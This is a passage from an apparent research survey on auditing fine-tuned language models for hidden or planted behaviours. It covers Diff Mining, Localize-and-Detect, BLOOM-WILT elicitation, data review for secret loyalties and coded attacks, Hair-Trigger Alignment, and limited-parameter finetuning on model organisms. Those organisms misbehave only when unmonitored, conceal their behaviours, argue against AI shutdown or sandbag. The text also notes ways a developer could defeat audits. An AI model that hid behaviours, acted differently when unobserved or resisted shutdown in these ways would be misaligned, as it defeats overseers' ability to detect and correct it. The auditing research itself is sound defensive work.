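The guarantee covers only the chosen score on the chosen kind of prompt. A model that acquired a secret loyalty would pass if none of the prompts activated that loyalty. The test is also slow to detect rare behaviour. A single prompt can at most double the money, so reaching 20 takes at least five prompts on which the new version stands out. If a dangerous behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000, finding five such prompts takes about 50,000 prompts on average. For behaviour that should never occur, an auditor can act on the first confirmed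 case.

### Diff Mining

An auditor who can read the probability a model gives every possible next token can look for traces of fine-tuning in its predictions on unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the fine-tuned model and its base on the same ordinary web pages, compares their logits (the raw token scores), and records which tokens the fine-tuned model favours more than the base does.

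Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and the first text is "The committee will meet on". The next table gives invented logits for this text, and the differences between the models for this text and two other texts.

| Next token | Base logit, text 1 | Fine-tuned logit, text 1 | Difference, text 1 | Difference, text 2 | Difference, text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 14.0 | 13.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
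| the | 12.5 | 12.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| cake | 1.0 | 4.1 | +3.1 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| oven | 0.5 | 2.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| Applied | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |

For each text, the auditor keeps the two tokens with the largest increases. These are "cake" and "oven" for the first and third texts, and "cake" and "Applied" for the second. The auditor then counts how many times each token was kept. The count is three for "cake", two for "oven" and one for "Applied", which suggests that the fine-tuning was related to baking.

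Sampled answers would not have revealed this. In the first text, the probability of "cake" rises from about 2 to 47 in a million, so both models would almost always write "Monday" or "the". Diff Mining can detect the change because it reads the probability directly and because the probability of the same token also rises in unrelated texts.

Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 token positions of 1,000 texts and finding the 100 tokens whose logits increase most at each position. They tested this on a small Qwen model whose fine-tuning had taught it false facts about baking. The logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94, while the logit for "Applied" rose at 20,179, by an average of 0.67. Counting how often a token ranked among the largest increases worked better than averaging the differences, which mostly gave noisy results.

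The method also works on models that conceal what they learned. One model had learned to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile", and its list included "selfies", "photographers" and "photos". Another had learned to prefer cats from training data containing only numbers, and its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry".

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. The most frequent tokens were forms of "AI", with "Kotlin", "chocolate", "aluminum", "atomic" and "decimal" further down the list. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the beliefs.

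But they already had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens to it. "Chocolate" is a useful clue, but an auditor without the list would be unlikely to get from "Perl" to the belief that reward models prefer Perl scripts with full syntax. Digits and common words such as "for" and "and" made up about a third of the top 52 tokens.

The beliefs that Diff Mining reveals depend on the text it uses. Multilingual text revealed colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems revealed "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. Diff Mining can therefore miss some beliefs, but this problem is milder than in text-only audits because many traces appear even in unrelated text.

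If a model learned several things, an auditor can group the tokens whose logits tend to rise together. Kocher and colleagues do this with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table of logit increases as a sum of a few patterns, each with its own set of tokens. For a model fine-tuned on both baking and Python comments, two of the five patterns were recognisably about baking and code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, probably from headings in the training documents.

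Diff Mining returns a list for every fine-tuned model, including harmless ones, so someone still has to judge what the list means. For a Llama model that had learned from another model's written reasoning, it returned "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data often moved pornographic words up the list, which an auditor could easily take for a sign of misuse.

### Localize-and-Detect

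Sun and colleagues built Localize-and-Detect to find models that insert planted content whenever they do a particular task, for example by mentioning Guatemala in every poem. The method gives a verdict on the model rather than a list, and the auditor does not know the task or the content beforehand.

The auditor begins with 141 candidate tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model writes up to 64 tokens in reply to every prompt, always choosing its most likely token. Both models then read this same text, and the auditor compares their next-token probabilities at each position. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

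½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 if the two models agree and 0.69 if they share no possible token. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.063. The auditor averages this over all positions and prompts for each task, and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

An auditor who sees only the five most likely tokens at each position should treat the remaining probability as a sixth token. Among 108 tampered versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the right task was in the top three for 76 with this method, compared with 73 using full probabilities and 65 using the five tokens alone. Diff Mining would lose much more from such a limit because it relies on changes to very unlikely tokens. Localize-and-Detect measures how much predictions change on the affected task, where the probabilities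 of likely tokens also change.

In the second step, the auditor samples 90 answers from each model for each of the three tasks. The auditor then looks for phrases of one to six words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's. Each phrase must also contain a word that is not in the prompt.

The full method identified the right task for 56 of the 108 models and a wrong one for one model, and classified the other 51 as clean. Many of the missed models rarely produced the planted content. The method identified the right task for 45 of the 53 models that produced it in at least 60% of answers on the affected task.

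False alarms were rare. In all three runs, the method flagged the same one of 30 clean models, because harmless fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its dialogue summaries. It also flagged one or two of another 48 clean models, depending on the run. One false alarm in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%, but the results from the second set make a rate that high unlikely.

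The comparison with the base model is needed to keep false alarms low. When Sun and colleagues gave the second step the right task but let it count phrases that the base model also used, it detected 107 of the 108 tampered models but also flagged at least one task for 28 of the 30 clean models.

Testing more tasks made the audit worse. When the researchers skipped the shortlist and searched all 141 tasks for recurring phrases, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 tampered ones. The full search also took about 31 times as much computing time as the shortlist. Each extra task gives a harmless phrase another chance to cross the threshold, so an auditor who widens the search needs a stricter threshold or a second test.

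The list of candidate tasks also has to include the affected one. When the researchers removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 tampered models as clean. Harmless training on many of the candidate tasks can hide the affected task too. In a test with 12 models, the method identified the right task for eight when the harmless training covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when it covered 40 or 100, because the extra training changed so many predictions. A shortlist of ten brought the number back to eight, but the second step then took 3.3 times as much computation.

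### Making rare behaviour easier to sample

Token probabilities can also help an auditor find examples of a behaviour that the model rarely shows. BLOOM-WILT, released in August 2026, does this by changing how tokens are picked from the model. It builds on BLOOM, an automated auditor from Anthropic. Given a one-sentence description of a behaviour, BLOOM invents scenarios in which the behaviour might appear, plays the user in each one and scores the resulting conversations from 0 to 10.

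BLOOM-WILT adds two techniques. The auditor tries each scenario several times, revising its strategy based on earlier scores. The program also runs the model twice for every token, once on the conversation as it stands and once with added instructions to show the behaviour and with the opening words of an answer that shows it. The program favours tokens that are likely in both runs.

In a simple version of this reweighting, the program multiplies the two probabilities for each token and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model would normally refuse with probability 0.90, say something neutral with probability 0.09 and say something harmful with probability 0.01. With the extra instructions, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The products are 0.090, 0.018 and 0.007, and rescaling them gives the harmful option a probability of 6% instead of 1%. Squaring the second set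 of probabilities before multiplying would raise it to 28%. BLOOM-WILT has one setting for the strength of this effect. It also excludes tokens whose ordinary probability is below a minimum, to avoid words that the model would almost never use at that point.

In its developers' tests of four models with about 3 to 4 billion weights on eight behaviours, BLOOM-WILT scored higher than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations, using the same amount of computing. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum. Revising the strategy alone raised it to 66%, while reweighting alone raised it to 99.5%, almost the whole increase. These percentages are average ratings of selected conversations, so they don't measure how often the model encourages self-harm in ordinary conversations.

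An elicited answer shows that the model can produce the behaviour through a series of individually plausible tokens. Developers can study the transcript or use it to train a monitor, but it does not show how often the behaviour occurs. The tokens in the elicited answers had an average ordinary probability of 56%, slightly more than in BLOOM's own answers. But a whole answer can be rare even if none of its tokens is. If a harmful answer depends on three choices that each have a probability of 10%, the model makes all three only once in 1,000 answers.

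The method can also bring out behaviour that would be unexpected in ordinary use. One of the eight behaviours was a harmless control, mentioning goblins in unrelated conversations. With reweighting, a Llama model answered a question about the chemistry of browning food by comparing the process to the social life of a goblin tribe. A high score is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning planted the behaviour, unless the base model or a similar clean model scores much lower under the same procedure.

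To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the auditor should rerun the conversation from the start without reweighting, since the model's earlier answers also came from the altered probabilities. The auditor would also need to know how often real users write messages like those in the conversation. Reweighting also requires the auditor to be able to describe the behaviour in advance. An auditor who had never considered that the model might be loyal to a particular politician would be unlikely to discover that loyalty by reweighting answers.

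### Reviewing fine-tuning jobs

A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer can also read the training data. In the secret-loyalty study, this worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate 100 random conversations from each of three training sets on a scale from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The sets contained different shares of poisoned conversations, the ones that taught the loyalty.

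| Poisoned share of the training set | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor was given no information about the politician or the condition. If the samples contained the expected numbers of poisoned conversations, it gave the top rating to roughly a third to a half of those conversations. The counts are very small, but one genuine example is enough to start an investigation. When 3.125% of conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. At 0.1%, the chance would be only about 10%, so a provider would have to read far more of the data.

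The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested could read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question the original and fine-tuned models, run a set of 330 harmful requests and write its own programs. It could also adapt the harmful requests to what it had found in the data. In one audit, it read three training examples in a secret code, worked out the code and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model answered in the same code.

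Reading the data helps with prompt coverage because the data often contain the condition that activates the behaviour. An agent that can only question the model has to guess the code or trigger phrase, which explains why questions alone caught so few attacks. The summary tool helped with a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, because an agent that looks at a few examples will usually miss the harmful ones.

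The main result, that the agent caught 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, is fragile. An agent that could read the data, question the models and adapt the harmful requests caught 47.7% at that rate. Adding the summary tool reduced this to 4.2%, and adding code as well raised it to 56.2%. At a 5% false positive rate, the agent caught between 58% and 60% with each of the three sets of tools. The large swings at 1% probably come from a few high scores for harmless models. The repeated audits included only five harmless models, so they also provide little information about how the agent would treat other customers' models.

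Some of the false alarms reflected a real loss of safety. One harmless job trained a model on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and afterwards the model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers to them were not very useful. Whether a provider should block such a job depends on whether it wants to prevent only deliberate attacks or any loss of safety.

Combining several audits may be the best way to reduce false alarms. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each model, then gave the reports to a lead auditor that could read the transcripts and investigate further. When the agents could only inspect the training data and question the models, this method caught 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. It takes more than ten times as much work as a single audit.

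Egler and colleagues also expect attackers to adapt by writing data that the agent cannot understand or that distracts it. The agent had the most trouble with a model that had learned harmful behaviour from lists of numbers written by another harmful model, because the attack was not visible in the data. The researchers' own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

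## Fine-tuning a model to find out what it hides

A test of a model's answers applies only to the weights that produced them. Customers often fine-tune a model after an auditor has approved it, and even harmless training data can weaken its refusals. An auditor can check for this by fine-tuning the model and testing it again. How quickly the model learns a behaviour may also show whether the behaviour was already hidden in it.

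### Equal outputs, different gradients

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., ICML 2026) proves that no amount of input-output testing can certify how a model will behave after an update. The paper defines alignment by a list of forbidden question-and-answer pairs, such as a request for help building a bomb and a reply with working instructions. A model is aligned if it never gives a forbidden answer, and robust to a set of training examples if it still gives none after one gradient step of any size on them. An auditor who asked every possible question would learn whether the model is aligned, but not whether it is robust.

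Two models can have the same outputs but different gradients. For example, the model f(x) = w₂w₁x returns x for every x whether its weights are balanced (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1) or lopsided (w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1), so an auditor can't tell the two versions apart by querying them.

We now train each version for one step on the input x = 1, using a loss that rises one for one with the output. The slope of the loss is w₂ with respect to w₁, and w₁ with respect to w₂. With a step size of 0.01, both weights of the balanced version fall to 0.99, and its output falls from 1 to 0.98. In the lopsided version, w₁ hardly changes, but the slope for w₂ is 10, so w₂ falls from 0.1 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, and the model now returns 0 for every input.

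A larger network has much more of this freedom. Suppose its last layers multiply a list of numbers by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂ with W₂A leaves every output unchanged, because A and A⁻¹ cancel, but it changes the gradients. Bakman and colleagues pick a forbidden answer to a question and express the network's output on that question after one training step as a function of A. By stretching A along a suitable direction, they can push this output as far up or down as they like. The output varies continuously with the amount of stretch, so some amount makes it equal the forbidden answer.

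The proof assumes a few mild conditions. The model must make some error on the training examples, since otherwise the gradient is zero. The forbidden question must also overlap with those examples in the network's internal representation, without being exactly parallel to them.

A second theorem extends this to many forbidden answers at once. A model can hide roughly one more answer for each unit added to its hidden layer. Bakman and colleagues tested this by training LoRA adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to hide random strings of tokens. A string counted as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before one gradient step and at least 0.9 after it. The largest number of strings an adapter could hide rose roughly in line with its rank. The researchers conclude that larger models can hide more, but they varied only the adapter's size, not the model's.

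### One step on harmless data

To find out whether real language models can behave like this, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to be fragile. They then took one gradient step, with a step size of 0.0001, on 32 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers.

They measured safety by using a classifier to judge the models' replies to harmful requests from the AdvBench set, honesty by counting correct answers to trivia questions, and privacy by asking about invented authors whose details the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table gives the results in per cent, including those for steps on three other sets of harmless examples: different Alpaca examples, another instruction set, Dolly, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

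| Fragile model and measure | Before | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, safe replies | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Llama, correct trivia answers | 54.9 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
| Llama, private details revealed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral, safe replies | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |
| Mistral, correct trivia answers | 61.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
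| Mistral, private details revealed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 17.5 | 0 |

The same steps hardly affected the original models. The original Llama model gave safe replies to 97.5% of the AdvBench requests before the Alpaca step and 97.3% after it.

Trivia scores fell, but the answers were fluent and wrong in a consistent way, which suggests that the step had not simply broken the model. *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, an informal post about the work, gives examples. An updated model claimed to be a sentient being from the planet Zorgon when asked whether it was an AI. It also answered seven when asked how many apples are left if you have five and give away two.

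More training didn't quickly repair the damage. After 200 steps on the other Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama model still gave safe replies to only 31.7% of the AdvBench requests. It also failed at every step size the researchers tried between 0.0001 and 0.001, although they had trained it only for 0.0001.

Attempts to produce the effect with very small steps failed. With a step size of 0.00001, the fragile Llama model was already unsafe before the update, with 54% safe replies, and one step changed this by only one percentage point.

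The reassuring results in the GSM8K column depend on the step size. In another test, a fragile Llama model trained for steps of 0.001 became unsafe after one step on GSM8K. Its average AdvBench score rose from 1.03 to 4.85 on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that such models exist. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces them, and the informal post says it is unlikely to. Milder cases, in which safety weakens over many harmless updates, may well be more common.

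The proof also builds a separate model for each set of training examples and each step size. Someone who wanted to plant a hair trigger would therefore have to guess how customers will fine-tune the model. In the experiments, examples from other datasets often worked too, so the guess can be quite rough.

The language models in the experiments don't quite match the theorem. In the proof, a fragile model has exactly the same outputs as a robust one, but the fragile Llama and Mistral models differ slightly from the originals even before the update. A thorough enough black-box test might detect the difference. Bakman and colleagues reply that a developer can add any known benchmark to the training so that the model passes it.

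More importantly, the theorem covers only tests that don't change the weights. An auditor who can change them can distinguish the two small models above. Raising w₂ by 0.001 raises the output at x = 1 by 0.001 in the balanced version and by 0.01 in the lopsided one. The test takes one extra forward pass and no backpropagation.

A customer with a fine-tuning interface can also get around the limit without seeing the weights, by uploading harmless examples and testing the resulting model. But this only shows the effect of that particular update. For example, an auditor who fine-tuned the fragile Llama model on mathematics problems with the smaller step size would have found almost nothing wrong. It would be better to try several step sizes and several kinds of data that customers are likely to use.

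### Learning speed as an audit signal

Fine-tuning can also reveal a behaviour that the model already shows in some situation the auditor hasn't thought of. The idea is that extending an existing behaviour to other situations takes less training than teaching a new one.

Researchers first used fine-tuning mainly to uncover hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* examined when fine-tuning is enough to unlock a password-locked model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap.

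One can also measure how much a model had to learn, using the quantity defined in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). To compute it, one trains the model on one example at a time, records its loss on each example before training on it, and adds up these losses. One then subtracts the final model's total loss on the same examples. The difference is the information that the model absorbed from the data.

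Suppose the final model has a loss of 0.5 on each of 100 examples. If the model learns the task from the first example, so that its loss during training is 3 on that example and 0.5 on the rest, the excess is 2.5. If the loss instead falls steadily from 3 to 0.5 over the 100 examples, the excess is about 125. In the experiments in *Bits That Count*, a few bits of information from a single example were often enough to elicit much of a model's best performance, if the model already had the ability.

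An ability differs from a tendency, though. Nearly every language model can write an angry reply, but few do so unprompted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning speed can also distinguish tendencies.

### Limited-parameter finetuning

Their method, limited-parameter finetuning, trains only a random part of the model and checks whether this is enough to bring out a behaviour. It goes as follows:

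1. Choose a behaviour to test for and collect a few hundred blatant examples of it. The examples don't need to include the situation that sets off the hidden behaviour.
2. Pick a random fraction p of the trainable parameters and freeze the others. Train the model on the examples, usually for 100 steps.
3. Every 10 steps, give the model new prompts and have another language model score how strongly its answers show the behaviour.
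4. Repeat the training with all the parameters, and divide the score from step 3 by the score from this run. Kane and colleagues call the result recovered elicitability. It is 0 if the limited training brought out nothing, and 1 if it did as well as training everything.
5. Repeat the procedure on controls. These can be similar models that aren't thought to have the behaviour, or other behaviours that this model isn't thought to have.

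If the model recovers much more of the behaviour than the controls do, this is evidence that it already had it.

The fraction p limits how much the model can learn in 100 steps. A random 5% of the parameters holds about 5% of the squared gradient, so a small gradient step on them lowers the loss about 5% as much as the same step on all the parameters.

Suppose training all the parameters makes 100 units of progress towards a behaviour, and training a fraction p of them makes 100p. A model that already has the behaviour might need 3 units to show it everywhere, while a clean model needs 30. Training 1% of the parameters is then too little for either model, 10% is enough only for the model with the hidden behaviour, and 100% is enough for both. The auditor can tell the models apart only by training between 3% and 30% of the parameters, and doesn't know these limits in advance.

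If this explanation is right, a lower learning rate or fewer steps should work much like training a smaller fraction of the parameters. Testing this would be useful because many fine-tuning interfaces let users set the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, but not which parameters to train.

### Planted behaviours

Kane and colleagues built five model organisms from Qwen3-8B. Each misbehaves only if its system prompt indicates that nobody reviews its answers. The five behaviours are agreeing with faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious dangers, stopping partway through a task, arguing against the shutdown of AI systems, and recommending quick fixes that do harm later. Each organism has a control model trained on similar prompts but always with good answers.

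The first attempt used ten text-only attacks, five of which prefilled the start of an answer and five of which dropped the assistant's role. Over 100 answers per attack, the model organisms revealed their behaviours no more often than the controls did. These attacks were mostly meant to get the model to describe or explain its behaviour. An auditor who thought to tell the model that nobody was checking its answers would probably have seen the behaviour directly.

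After limited-parameter finetuning with 450 blatant examples and 5% of the parameters, the organism scored higher than its control for all five behaviours. The gap was widest at 3% to 10% of the parameters for most behaviours, and at 10% to 50% for stopping partway through tasks.

In a harder test, the researchers removed the controls and trained each organism on all five sets of examples. At 5%, four of the five organisms recovered nearly all of their own behaviour and much less of the others. If each organism had been equally likely to do best on any of the five sets, at least four would do best on their own set less than 1% of the time. The exception was the organism that leaves tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the models learned well, possibly because its examples are lists of small jobs rather than ordinary prose.

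Kane and colleagues then turned to 13 AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. Kane's team kept the seven that showed their behaviour clearly when given a suitable prompt. It dropped the other six, including the one biased towards Russian interests and the one that flatters its users.

This time the training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but were not instances of it. In the 200 examples for the model that praises Anthropic staff, the assistant enthusiastically agrees with people in other settings, such as a bookshop manager who wants to keep a new window display although a trial showed that it reduced visitor numbers. For a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the examples were dismissive of safety checks inside AI companies.

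All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when the researchers trained 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters. This is encouraging, because a real auditor will rarely guess a hidden behaviour exactly. But the seven were the easiest of the 13 to recognise, so the result is little evidence of how the method would do on subtle behaviours. The comparison with the original model is also weak, because the AuditBench models had been through two rounds of extra training, which might have made them quicker to pick up any odd behaviour. A better control would be an AuditBench model with a different hidden behaviour, trained on the same examples.

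### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than natural ones, so Kane and colleagues also tested two open-weight models with known quirks. Gemma3-27b-it, from Google, tends to express what looks like distress when it fails at a task over several turns. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it had no means of running.

They compared each quirk with two behaviours that the model wasn't thought to have. For Gemma, these were answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. For Qwen, they were lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had run an automated search for prompts that bring out odd behaviour in Qwen. The search found prompts that produced the false claims about running code, but none that produced anger in about a million attempts, and none that produced recommendations of hard drugs in about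 920,000.

The table shows the results from training 5% of the adapter's parameters. The starting score is out of 100.

| Model | Behaviour | Score before training | Recovered elicitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Apparent distress | 15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | Answering in Greek | 0 | 0.00 |
| Gemma | Mentioning birds | 0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen | Claiming to have run code | 1 or less | 0.64 |
| Qwen | Lashing out | 1 or less | 0.00 |
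| Qwen | Recommending hard drugs | 1 or less | 0.00 |

The 95% intervals are 0.60 to 1.27 for Gemma's distress and 0.50 to 0.78 for Qwen's claims about code.

The figure of 0.89 for Gemma overstates the effect of the training. Gemma scored 15 for distress before any fine-tuning, 35 after training on 5% of the parameters, and 39 after training on all of them. An untrained Gemma would already have a recovered elicitability of 15/39, or 0.38. The limited training raised the score by 20 points and full training raised it by 24, which gives a ratio of 0.83. That is still high, but Gemma's distress wasn't completely hidden before training.

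The researchers also compared Gemma with two models of similar size that don't show the same distress, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Training 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters was enough for Gemma to reach the level of distress that full training produced, but not for the other two.

The Qwen3.6 result is easier to interpret, because all three behaviours started near zero and an independent search had already established which one the model shows. Anger first appeared at 10%, with a recovered elicitability of 0.24, and recommendations of hard drugs first appeared at 15%, with a recovered elicitability of 0.11.

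However, Qwen might have been slow to learn to insult users and recommend drugs because it had to overcome earlier training, and not because it lacked a hidden tendency to do so. Developers train models hard against both behaviours, and probably less hard against false claims of having run code. The examples also came from different models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing those about running code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the other two sets. And with only three behaviours, the right one would come out on top a third of the time by luck. A much stronger test would add several equally unwelcome behaviours, some that the model is known to show and some that it is not.

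### Limits of the method

The auditor has to name the behaviour before testing for it. Related examples were enough for the AuditBench models, but nobody knows how closely the examples have to match the behaviour. The method also doesn't reveal what triggers a behaviour, so after a positive result the auditor still has to search for prompts that bring it out in the original model.

Testing many behaviours takes many runs. In the tests on Qwen3-8B, 993 runs took 291 hours on a single GPU. Testing 100 behaviours at five fractions, with three random seeds and one control model, would take 3,000 runs, or about 880 hours. Frontier models are much larger and would take far longer.

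Trying several fractions also makes a clean model more likely to look suspicious. The best fraction ranged from 3% to 50% in these experiments, and the researchers could see afterwards which ones worked. An auditor would need to choose a rule in advance, such as averaging over all the fractions, and use clean models to set the threshold. Kane and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. They haven't measured how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or flags a clean model, or compared it with other audits under realistic conditions.

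The two-weight example suggests one source of false alarms. One training step changed the lopsided version's output about 50 times as much as the balanced version's, although the two had behaved identically in every situation. Learning speed therefore depends partly on how a model's weights are arranged, not only on its behaviour. Testing other behaviours on the same model as controls helps, because a model that learns everything quickly will learn those quickly too.

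A developer who wanted to hide something might also train the model to learn the suspect behaviour slowly. Several groups have tried to make models resist harmful fine-tuning, for legitimate reasons. According to Bakman and colleagues, later attacks got around such defences, so effective resistance may be hard to build. But an auditor with a fixed procedure and only 100 training steps is easier to defeat than an attacker who can keep trying.

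### Updates without backpropagation

Limited-parameter fine-tuning uses gradients, so someone has to run backpropagation, but it doesn't have to be the auditor. Kane and colleagues suggest that providers could modify their fine-tuning interfaces to let customers choose what fraction of the parameters to train. The auditor would then need only black-box access. The provider would also have to accept training data full of bad behaviour, which its filters might reject, and the auditor would have to trust the provider to carry out the training as requested.

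An auditor who has the weights but can't run backpropagation could try the same test with MeZO. If MeZO needed 32 times as many steps as ordinary training, as it did with OPT-13B, 100 steps would become 3,200, or 6,400 forward passes on a batch of examples, for each behaviour, fraction and control. The test would be slow but feasible for a small model.

A bigger problem is that each step also moves the weights randomly. Suppose an auditor wants to imitate one gradient step of size 0.0001 on a model with 3 billion weights, using 100 MeZO steps of size 0.000001. On average, the 100 steps add up to the gradient step, but the random part of their movement is about 5,500 times as long as the useful part. Unless the loss is flat in most directions, this random movement may change the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the training examples. The auditor would need a control copy whose weights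 move just as far in random directions.

It may be better to measure slopes without training the model. Let a be the gradient of the loss on the training examples, and b the gradient of the loss on a suspect answer. A small gradient step of size η on the training examples lowers the loss on the suspect answer by about η(a·b). The auditor can estimate a·b by measuring the slopes of both losses along the same random directions, multiplying the two slopes for each direction, and averaging the products. This takes four forward passes per direction.

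The accuracy depends on the angle between a and b. If their cosine is 0.5, fifty directions give a standard error of about 32% of the true value. If the cosine is 0.05, the auditor needs about 4,000 directions for the same accuracy.

If a tiny amount of harmless fine-tuning can make a model harmful, the lengths of the gradients might be enough to reveal it. Suppose one harmless step of size 0.0001 raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 55%, which lowers that answer's loss by 4. Then a·b must average 40,000 over the step. Since a·b can't exceed the product of the two lengths, the gradients must be long, for example 200 each. The auditor can estimate a length with about 100 forward passes and compare it with the lengths for ordinary models of the same kind.

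No published experiment seems to have tried these measurements on fragile models or on models with hidden behaviours. The measurements could also miss a behaviour, because they describe the loss only at the current weights. A slope that is small at first can become steep partway through a step, and the first step may predict the next hundred poorly. For example, when Kane and colleagues trained all of the adapter's parameters on Gemma, the model's distress score rose to 61 after 20 steps and then fell to 39 by the end.

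## Comparing detection with and without internal access

The audits described so far mostly used different models, so their success rates are weak evidence about which kind of access is most reliable for finding hidden behaviour. In a fair comparison, auditors with different access examine the same models. In the few studies that do this, methods that use only prompts or token probabilities have mostly matched or outperformed methods that use a model's internals. But almost none of those internal methods used gradients, so the value of gradient access is still largely untested.

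### The argument for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues gave several reasons in 2024 for thinking that black-box access is not enough. A language model accepts too many inputs for anyone to test them all, so auditors try the ones they think are relevant and can miss jailbreaks and backdoors. An auditor who sees only the final output can't separate the model from any filters the developer has put around it. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying problem.

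With white-box access, an auditor can also use gradients to search for prompts that cause bad behavior, examine the model's internal workings, and fine-tune it to look for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues describe gradient-based prompt searches as more reliable and efficient than black-box ones. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

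*Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that no amount of questioning can certify how a model will behave after an update. In the secret-loyalty audit, reading a sample of the training data worked better than questioning the model. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models Cedar and Oak, but fine-tuning them on one correct demonstration restored their full performance.

However, most of the 2024 argument is about which techniques each level of access allows. An auditor with more access can do everything that an auditor with less can, but may not find more in limited time. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also points out advantages of black-box audits, which show how the system would behave in practice and use tests that work on any kind of model. The paper leaves open when an audit needs stronger access, which is a question for experiments.

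### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench partly to compare auditing tools. Its 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching a model the behaviour (example conversations or invented documents), and two ways of training it not to confess. The milder method is supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which another model has rewritten the confessions. The stronger method, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), also trains the model not to produce the original confessions.

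The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one of the 13 configurations, it can only chat with the model and set its system prompt. Each of the other 12 adds a different tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the auditor makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

Seven of the tools are black-box. Three let the agent start the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text without chat formatting. Three more add a helper model to these techniques, which writes many different prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. The seventh supplies 50 conversations from the automated auditor Petri.

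The other five tools are white-box:

- Two steering tools add a direction to the model's activations while it writes. One direction comes from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, the other from the difference between prefills that elicit confessions and ordinary ones.
- A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that people can often interpret, such as "government regulation".
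- The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next token.
- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

The table gives the share of audits in which one of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
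| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

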